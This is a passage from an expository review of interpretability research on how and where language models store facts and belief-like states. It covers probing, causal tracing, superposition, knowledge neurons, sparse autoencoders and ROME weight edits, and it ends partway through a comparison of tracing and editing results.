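# Where and how language models encode beliefs: distributed, localised, and in what geometry

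## What would count as a belief in a language model, and as its location?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Doing this well requires some record of such things as which country a city is in, whether an earlier claim was true, and what a character in a story has seen. Researchers have found states inside these models that behave in some ways like beliefs about such things. We can call them belief-like structures. A belief-like structure is an internal state that carries information about how things are and that the model uses to produce its output. The term leaves open whether the state is a belief in the full sense.

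Anyone who wants to correct one false fact in a model, or to check whether its answers match what it internally treats as true, has to know where to look. Published results seem to conflict, with some experiments pointing to a handful of neurons or a narrow band of layers and others to information spread widely across the network. The conflict is partly real, but it also arises because "belief" and "localised" each have several meanings.

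### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain it with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. Because the prediction is computed only from the vector for "in", any information about New Orleans that it depends on must first reach that vector.

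The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite it. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each layer takes two steps, and each step reads the vector and adds something to it:

x′ = x + (output of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP)

An attention head moves information between positions. It scores the current position and each earlier one for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. A head working at "in" can therefore copy information the model has already computed at "Orleans". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the layer) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function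 to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to produce a vector that is added to the stream. The numbers that come out of the non-linear function are the activations of the neurons. On one common reading, a neuron's incoming connections act as a pattern detector, and its outgoing connections determine what it adds to the stream when the pattern is present.

Since every step is an addition, the final score for "Louisiana" is a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the original token. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each component contributed. But the sum shows only direct contributions. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing to the score directly and still matter a great deal, because a later MLP depends on its output.

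Later sections rely on the distinction between weights and activations. Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, and it computes new ones for each text.

### How researchers look inside

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property off a model's activations. The researcher runs true and false statements through the model, saves a vector for each, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart from the vectors alone. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two texts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Causal tracing, a well-known use of patching, garbles the subject of a factual sentence and then restores the clean activations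 one place at a time. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change what the model does. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that single features will be easier for people to understand than single neurons.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts these methods by an old division in the philosophy of mind. On some theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so one looks at what causes the state. Probes test for this kind of information. On other theories, a state represents whatever it is used for, so one looks at its effects, which is what patching and steering test. Neither kind of test works well alone, and Chalmers notes that theories of mental content increasingly appeal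 to both information and use.

An experiment with the board game Othello shows how probing and intervention combine. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes to read from its activations which squares held which tiles. The probes showed only a correlation, and correlations are easy to find in a vector with thousands of entries. But when the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on a square to the pattern for a white one, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. This is strong evidence that the network has some sort of model of the board.

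### Three things called belief

A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France still has this information while it processes a soup recipe. The information is in the weights, and the model can use it when a prompt makes it relevant. This is a stored belief, which corresponds to what philosophers call a dispositional belief, the kind people keep while asleep.

An active belief is information present in the activations while the model processes a text. When the model reads "Paris is the capital of Italy" and something in its activations marks the sentence as false, that mark is an active judgement. Chalmers makes the same distinction, placing dispositional attitudes in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. A model can have either kind of belief without the other. A badly worded question may fail to bring out a fact stored in the weights, and a model halfway through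 a story can treat it as true that the key is in the chest, even though the weights never stored that information.

The third sense comes from probability theory. A belief state is a probability distribution over hidden possibilities, which an ideal reasoner updates as each new token arrives. Suppose somebody is tossing one of two coins, and you don't know which. One lands heads half the time and the other three-quarters of the time. You start by giving each coin a probability of 0.5. After one head, the probability that it is the biased coin is 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6, and after a second head it is about 0.69. Tracking this probability would help a network predict the tosses, and researchers have looked for such numbers, and the shapes they form, in small trained models. Unlike a true/false mark, a belief state covers all the alternatives at once, and it need not match any sentence in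 the text.

Chalmers's essay describes a goal that this research might eventually reach, "thought logging", in which a system takes a full description of an AI and lists the AI's beliefs, goals and degrees of belief as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. Knowing which concepts are active would not be enough to produce such a log. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", and the system could believe, want or merely suppose the same proposition. To avoid arguing over whether machines have minds, Chalmers uses generalised attitudes, defined loosely enough that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

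No existing method comes close to producing a thought log. To probe for propositions, researchers have to train a separate probe for each one and know beforehand whether it is true. An SAE does give an open-ended list, but mostly of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than beliefs, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. In a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest dictionary had 34 million features, about a hundred of them active at a time. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

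### Four conditions

For the active, true-or-false kind of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. To the common objection that a language model only predicts text and so cannot believe anything, they reply that what training rewards is different from how the trained system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth at least some of the time because doing so helps them reproduce.

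Accuracy means that what we read from the representation is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer. If the model has beliefs, true ones ought to explain part of its success. Testing for accuracy requires questions with settled answers, but on those questions many other properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners think. Herrmann and Levinstein had found a cruder version of this problem in earlier work on probes built by Azaria and Mitchell. The probes separated true from false statements with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but their data contained no negated sentences. When negations were added, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

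Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other. High confidence in a statement should go with low confidence in its negation, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the method works on A and on B, it should also work on "A and B". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should sum to one. Coherence alone is weak evidence, for the same reason as accuracy, because the method could be detecting another fairly coherent property, such as "most Westerners believe it".

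Uniformity requires that one way of reading the representation work across subjects. A representation fails this condition even if the same line in activation space marks truth for both geography and arithmetic, but with the sign reversed. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the condition is partly for researchers' convenience, because a uniform representation lets them train a probe on questions with known answers and then use it to read off the model's view on questions without known answers.

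The use criterion requires the model to use the representation as a belief when it produces its output. Suppose a model represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as true and recommends taking one in the rain. If we push the activation for that statement towards "false", the recommendation should get worse. Such tests are simple for grammar, where changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are". Belief is harder to test because how a system uses a belief depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they produce different text.

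Uniformity seems different from the other three conditions, because it concerns where and how the model tracks the truth rather than whether it does so and acts on it. It therefore builds a claim about location into the definition of belief. A model that tracked truth by one mechanism in geography and by another in arithmetic would fail this condition, but it might know just as much as a model that met it. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, without a single belief-like representation. A failure of uniformity is thus best read as a finding about geometry. The conditions also mostly don't address the other two senses of belief. A fact in the weights has no activation to read until something triggers its recall. Whether something counts as a belief state depends on how it changes from token to token, and Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave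 the question of coherence over time open.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which map internal features onto beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation has to start from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein had argued nearly the reverse, that a language model offers little behaviour to go on (one cannot pay it to bet honestly), while its insides are completely open to inspection. Their point about behaviour was stronger in 2024 than it is for models that now act as agents over long tasks, but their point about inspection still holds. The condition of use also already requires behavioural evidence, since no one can establish that it is met without watching what the model does.

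### What "localised" can mean

Calling a fact localised, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, could mean several things. A small set of weights might hold the fact, so that changing those weights changes the fact. One component, such as a single MLP, might supply it when the model answers. It might become readable at a certain layer, or it might lie along a direction, which is a line in activation space along which some quantity varies. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false. For example, a fact might be stored across the weights of ten layers and still produce, once active, a clean signal along one direction in the residual stream.

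Information can also be readable at a layer without being used there. Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a probe at layer 20 may detect something that layer 5 wrote, even if no later layer uses it. Patching can mislead in a different way, because disabling a head that only carries the answer from one position to another ruins the output even though the fact isn't stored in that head.

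Most of the disagreement about "distributed" representation concerns directions, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its state is a pair of numbers. If a feature lies along (1, 0), the first neuron alone carries it. Now suppose one feature, of strength *s*, lies along (1, 1) and another, of strength *t*, lies along (1, −1). The state is then (*s* + *t*, *s* − *t*). If *s* = 3 and *t* = 1, the neurons' values are 4 and 2. Neither value alone determines the strength of either feature, but half their sum is exactly *s* and half their difference is exactly *t*.

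Setting the first neuron to zero changes the state to (0, 2). The first feature drops from 3 to 1 and the second flips from 1 to −1, so an experimenter who works neuron by neuron will conclude that the two features are mixed together. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead changes the state to (1, −1), which eliminates the first feature and leaves the second at 1. Each feature is spread over both neurons, but either can be removed without changing the other. Whether this counts as localised depends on whether the units are neurons or directions.

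Ferrando and colleagues explain that individual neurons would have no special status in a purely linear network, because one could rotate a layer's activations and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the result. A nonlinear function applied to each neuron's value separately breaks this symmetry, so features may tend to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such function acting on its separate entries, so it is reasonable to ask which direction in the stream holds a belief, but it makes little sense to ask which entry does.

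A plane has room for only two perpendicular features. A network uses superposition when it stores more features than its space has dimensions. For example, a plane can hold three features at 120 degrees to each other, each measured by how far the state reaches along its direction. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ignoring the negative values recovers the right answer. If the first two are active together, the readings become ½, ½ and −1, so both come through at half strength. The scheme works as long as features are rarely active at the same time, because they interfere with each other when they are. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a network can store far more features than it has neurons. As a result, a single neuron will respond to many unrelated things.

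### An objection from 1990

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that networks of the same general kind as language models contain no beliefs. They start from the everyday view that beliefs are separate states, each with a content and able to cause things by itself, which they call propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler claims that he stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would show that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one Clouseau reasoned from.

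They then trained a small network, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and one output, to judge 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). It learned all of them and generalised to new ones, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". But no single part of the network holds the proposition that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many weights and hidden units, and each weight helps encode many propositions. They argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the belief about dogs played a part in some other answer. A second network, trained on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", had different weights throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the added belief. They conclude that if the mind works like this, there are no beliefs, much as there turned out to be no phlogiston, but they take no stand on whether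 it does.

The belief might be the pattern of activation over the hidden units, since "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern of four numbers. Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last for years, while these patterns are brief. You have long believed that kangaroos are marsupials, probably without thinking of it today. Distinguishing stored from active belief answers most of this objection, because the two need not be in the same place. Their next objection is harder to answer. If the stored belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, then all such dispositions depend on the same weights, and one cannot be active while another is inactive.

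Some critics deny that everyday psychology requires this much. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defends a minimalist version that distributed networks could satisfy. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, accept the requirement and offer a network as a counterexample. Such a counterexample succeeds only if the same encoding is both distributed and causally separate, and it is easy to end up with a network in which some parts are distributed and others are causally separate.

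The two-neuron layer suggests how a single encoding could be distributed and discrete at once. Its features share both neurons, yet one can delete either feature without changing the other. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated something like this and conceded that a hidden system of discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of finding one on their critics.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found that whole tasks can separate more cleanly across combinations of neurons than across single neurons. They took their standard of proof from neurology, where damage to one part must impair function A and spare B, and damage to another part must do the opposite. They trained recurrent networks (an older design, which processes its input step by step) on 11 cognitive tasks, then tried to separate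 two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose neurons use the smooth, saturating tanh function, sorting the neurons into two groups by how strongly each task drove them gave a separation score of 0.00, and searching for a better sorting raised it only to 0.08. Rotating the activation space before sorting raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. Networks with a different non-linear function, softplus, already scored 0.59 neuron by neuron, so how far neurons specialise depends partly on a design choice unrelated to the tasks.

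This is enough to break the inference from "no neuron stands for anything in particular" to "nothing discrete is in there", but it doesn't show that the discrete things are beliefs. The separated items are two entire skills, chosen because they have nothing in common, whereas Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train share most of their background. In language models, Saha and colleagues separated grammar from meaning and tested whether each subspace (a set of several directions) picked out the right neighbouring sentences. They did not test whether removing a subspace made the model fail, so the result is evidence that the information is present, but not yet that the model uses it. The 1990 network had sixteen propositions to fit into four hidden units, which have room for only four perpendicular directions, so the objection may still hold for that network. A large language model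 has thousands of dimensions but also vastly more facts, which brings back superposition and some interference between beliefs.

Tests for beliefs can also be too permissive, because a researcher who may redescribe a network's activations in any way will find nearly anything in them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) warns that looser rules for matching a network to a set of variables may let in too many claims about what the network represents. Saha and colleagues guard against this by allowing only linear maps, limiting how far these can stretch the space, and testing on data the map was not fitted to. For single beliefs, the decisive experiment would use the Clouseau case. Removing the subspace for the closed hotel should block the conclusions that rest on the hotel but not those that rest on the train, and removing the subspace for the train should do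 the reverse.

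## Are facts stored in particular neurons or layers?

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers presented evidence that language models store facts in small, identifiable parts of their MLPs. They worked mainly with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and later work has qualified most of their findings. But researchers still use their vocabulary and many of their methods, and the later objections are hard to follow without knowing the original work.

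### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the two matrices of an MLP work like a lookup table. Each neuron has a key (its row of the first matrix) and a value (its row of the second). For an incoming vector x, keys k₁, k₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, the layer's output is

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

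plus a constant, where f is the MLP's non-linear function. The better x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer writes into the residual stream. If some key matched text about the Space Needle and its value raised the score of "Seattle", that one neuron would hold a fact.

Geva and colleagues studied what keys match in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked 160 keys at random and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often concerned meaning, and one key responded to passages about television shows. The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words.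 In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the actual next word in the passage that most activated the corresponding key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

However, a topic or a phrase ending is far from being a fact. The neurons also act in combination. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. The study that introduced keys and values therefore already contained evidence against the simplest local picture, in which each fact has its own neuron.

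### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went looking for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, an older transformer that reads a text in both directions and fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron they computed an attribution score:

attribution = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

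Here ā is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is the slope of P. The method raises the activation gradually from zero to its normal level and adds up the resulting changes in the probability of "Dublin", so a neuron scores highly if the answer depends on it.

The researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, repeated the search with other phrasings of the same fact, and then kept only the neurons that most phrasings shared. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The small number partly reflects the method, because for each relation (capital of, born in and so on) they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between 2 and 5.

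Changing the neurons' activations gave better evidence. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed the probability by less than 2% either way. Two facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. The neurons for Ireland's capital were strongly active on web sentences stating that Dublin is the capital, but much less active on one calling Dublin an iconic destination.

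Still, a 29% drop leaves 71% of the probability in place, so the rest of the network either contributed most of it from the start or compensated for the loss. Dai and colleagues also rewrote the neurons' values to try to produce a different answer, which became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. Doing the same to random neurons never worked.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the question by damaging the model's input and checking which internal states could repair the answer. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and reads from left to right as current models do. Causal tracing takes three runs:

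- In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves every activation.
- In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
- In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and lets the model carry on from there.

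The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer with that state restored, minus its probability in the corrupted run. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" (illustrative) |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.80 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 |
| Corrupted, layer-15 state restored at the last token of "Space Needle" | 0.45 |
| Corrupted, layer-15 state restored at "is" | 0.12 |

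The noise lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.70. Restoring the state at the end of the name has an indirect effect of 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, so this one vector recovers half the loss. Restoring the state at "is" recovers only 0.02. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows how much of the loss each state recovers.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring hidden states helped most in two places. One was the last layers at the last token, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from the state there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the layer-15 state recovered 8.7 percentage points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

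Restoring a state might help only because the state identifies the subject, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The effect of the early states therefore depends on the MLPs in between, and the researchers suggested that this is where the model recalls the fact. On their account, the middle MLPs receive a vector that identifies the subject and add stored information about it, and attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the sentence.

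This is localisation to a type of component, a band of layers and a token position, but not to a single layer. Restoring the output of a single MLP did almost nothing, so the MLP figures come from restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Individual facts can also differ from the averages. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the state that mattered was at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" contributed little.

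Dai and colleagues found their neurons near the top of the network, whereas tracing pointed to the middle. This may be partly because the two methods examined different tokens. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where BERT has to produce the answer and one would expect the relevant computation to happen in late layers. The strong effect that tracing found in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL is at the subject's name, several tokens before the answer.

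### Knowledge or word patterns?

Neurons on which an answer depends may not hold knowledge. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the search for knowledge neurons on the grammatical agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, which isn't a fact about the world. The search worked just as well. The same BERT neuron turned up for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and another turned up for most combinations with "this" or "that". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

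When the researchers silenced the plural neuron, the model gave lower probabilities to "two", "both" and "several" before plural nouns, as expected if the neuron encoded a grammatical rule. But the probability of "scattered" also fell, and that word is only more common with plurals, since English grammar also allows it with a singular noun ("scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to appear together rather than the rule. Silencing it shifted many probabilities, but editing such neurons reversed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases.

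When Niu and colleagues used causal tracing on grammatical agreement, they could not distinguish separate early and late regions, and they report that many factual prompts don't show them either. They also tested ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting one fact in one MLP layer. After an edit changing Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with Rome but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. In LLaMA-2 7B, the edits always changed the target sentence but changed the reversed one only about a third of the time. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

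That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A method that looks for influential neurons should find some for grammar as well as for facts, so finding both leaves open what the fact neurons contain. The reversal failures show that an edit didn't carry over, but they don't show that the unedited model fails to connect Ottawa and Canada in both directions. It may store the two directions separately, as Meng and colleagues suggested. The results do undermine the idea that changing such a unit changes a belief in any rich sense. The edited model fails a simple version of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed coherence condition, because it outputs a claim in one wording but not in another.

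Another weakness of the attribution score is that a neuron can influence an answer without containing any of it. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the method to the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked among the top twenty for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers included some as different as Paris and Jupiter. Zeroing each prompt's top twenty neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons strengthen or weaken signals that attention has already brought in. The experiment covers only one layer of a very small model, well above the layers that tracing picks out. It also doesn't overturn the BERT results, where neurons for unrelated facts hardly overlapped. But it shows that a high attribution score alone cannot establish that a neuron stores a fact.

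### Different neurons for different phrasings

If a fixed set of neurons holds a fact, "The capital of Ireland is ___" and "Ireland's capital city is ___" should lead to the same set. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They found the neurons for several phrasings of each fact and calculated a consistency score, which is the number of neurons found for more than one phrasing divided by the number found for any. For example, if three phrasings lead to neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}, only one of the eight neurons appears more than once, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125.

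Real scores were often even lower. Using a fixed cut-off, the researchers found that 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b were inconsistent under all three attribution methods. These percentages depend on the cut-off, and a stricter one would have raised them. Even the facts classed as consistent in LLaMA3-8b had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the neurons for one phrasing to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the erasure scored 0.34 on that phrasing (1 would be complete success) but only 0.04 on other phrasings. Zeroing the neurons for all the phrasings together raised the score on other phrasings to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text.

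Their explanation is that neurons are tied to a particular question more than to a fact, and that attention selects which neurons are used for each question. When they weakened the strongest attention connections for a question, that question's neurons became much less active, while the activity of neurons for other phrasings of the same fact hardly changed.

A less radical reading is that some of the neurons the search finds could affect the final answer by handling the wording of the sentence, while the fact itself is stored elsewhere. Dai and colleagues had taken this view and discarded neurons found for only a few phrasings, treating them as false positives. So the two studies disagree partly about which neurons to count. When Chen and colleagues chose neurons that were strongly and consistently active across phrasings, erasure in LLaMA3-8b carried over to other phrasings with a score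 of 0.30 and raised perplexity by only 9%. This favours a small shared core, but 0.30 is still far from erasing the fact under every phrasing.

### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Superposition may also explain why neurons give such untidy results, since it would make each neuron take part in many facts. Four of the same researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give better units. Their paper, *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), compared SAE features with knowledge neurons in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2.

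They removed the units most active for each fact and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the smaller model, it fell by about 85% when they removed features of the residual stream just after the MLP, and by about 45% when they removed neurons. Removing one of these features lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing one neuron. The features were also easier to describe. Another language model's predictions of how active each unit would be correlated with the actual activations at about 0.63 for the features and 0.18 for the neurons. Results in the larger model were similar.

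The 85% and 45% figures aren't quite comparable, because the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers and attention heads have added, whereas the neurons belong to the MLPs. Features that the researchers extracted from the MLP activations are a fairer match for neurons, and removing those cut the probability by 73%, still well above the 45% for neurons. But researchers disagree about how much easier the features are to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the MLP's own keys and values are nearly as good in this respect.

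Better features would also give only limited evidence about how facts are stored. If removing one feature stops the model from answering "Dublin", the answer depended on a compact set of activations on that occasion, but the stored fact could still be spread over many weights.

### Neurons for people and places

Single neurons are still relevant, however. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one person or place whatever the sentence is about. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked neurons by how strongly and consistently they responded at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the people and places.

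They then multiplied the output of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump barely moved. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. In another experiment, they took questions that the model answered correctly and replaced the name with an X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They gave X a vector averaged over many names and switched on one neuron. The right answer was among the model's top five words for 63% of the questions when they used the matching neuron, and for under 2% when they used the neuron for another person or place. Most misspellings and alternative forms of Obama's name led to the same neuron.

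This is the clearest single-neuron result so far, but reversing and tripling an activation is a harsher intervention than removing it, the names were all famous, and the effects were weaker in the six other models that Yona and colleagues tried. More importantly, such a neuron doesn't seem to hold a fact. Switching on the Obama neuron helps the model retrieve many different facts about Obama, so the neuron supplies the person's identity, and the later layers still have to find the spouse or the birthplace. This fits reasonably well with the tracing results, in which the subject's identity comes first and the middle MLPs then add information about it.

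### From activations to weights

Apart from some small trials of rewriting and erasing, these experiments changed activations rather than weights, so their strongest evidence about storage is indirect. In the models that Meng and colleagues traced, recall usually depends on MLPs in the middle layers, so the weights of those MLPs probably hold much of the information. Nobody has shown that a typical fact is confined to a few neurons' weights, and the results for different phrasings are hard to reconcile with that idea. It is also hard to prove the opposite by switching components off. If recall runs along redundant routes, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) maintains, an answer may survive the loss of a place that stored it.

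Researchers have studied where a fact can be read from a model, which units the answer depends on, and which weights can be changed to alter it, but seldom all three for the same fact in the same model. They have studied the link between where a fact can be read and which weights alter it the least. A more direct test of storage is to change a chosen set of weights and see whether the fact changes under every phrasing while other facts stay the same. The results of this test still need careful interpretation, because the layers where tracing effects peak are often not the best ones to edit, and a successful edit might override a fact from a place where the model never stored it.

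## Does editing a fact show where it is stored?

Changing a model's answer by editing certain weights does not prove that the model stored the fact in those weights. Researchers often test whether they have located something in a network by changing the network at that place. But an edit can produce the same new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, either by replacing the stored information or by adding something elsewhere that outweighs it.

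### What a ROME edit changes

Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their tracing results on the model's weights. ROME changes only W, the second matrix of a single MLP.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs a key, a pattern that identifies the subject. Geva and colleagues had given every neuron its own key, but here the key k* is the whole list of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random lead-ins. ROME then searches for a value v*, an output vector that would make the model complete the sentence with "Paris". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle stays a tower. Finally, ROME adds to W a rank-one matrix, which is the product of two vectors a and b:

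W′ = W + abᵀ, so for any key k, W′k = Wk + (b · k)a

For any key k, the edit changes the output only by adding the vector a multiplied by b · k. In the simplest version, a is v* − Wk*, the gap between the desired output and the old one, and b is k* scaled so that b · k* = 1. The Space Needle's key, k*, then produces exactly v*. The output for a key with b · k = 0.1 changes by a tenth as much, and the output for a key perpendicular to b doesn't change. The real method also adjusts b using activations from Wikipedia text, to change the outputs for common keys as little as possible.

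In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, editing a fact made the new answer more probable than the true one essentially every time on the edited prompt, and 96.4% of the time on rephrasings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Meng and colleagues also tried editing at other layers and tokens. Edits generalised to rephrasings best when made at the last token of the subject's name, with the strongest results at layer 18. Tracing had identified the same region, and they took the match as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

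But ROME can edit a fact without locating where the old one is stored. It needs only a layer that receives the subject's identity and whose output can still affect the answer.

### Fact by fact, the match disappears

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, which can match even when the results for individual facts don't. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT work well at layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by replacing stored information, it should work less well on facts that the model stores outside the edited layers.

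For each fact and layer, the researchers measured the tracing effect, meaning the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP outputs. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)

Here P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raised P from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.90.

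At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were, if anything, slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

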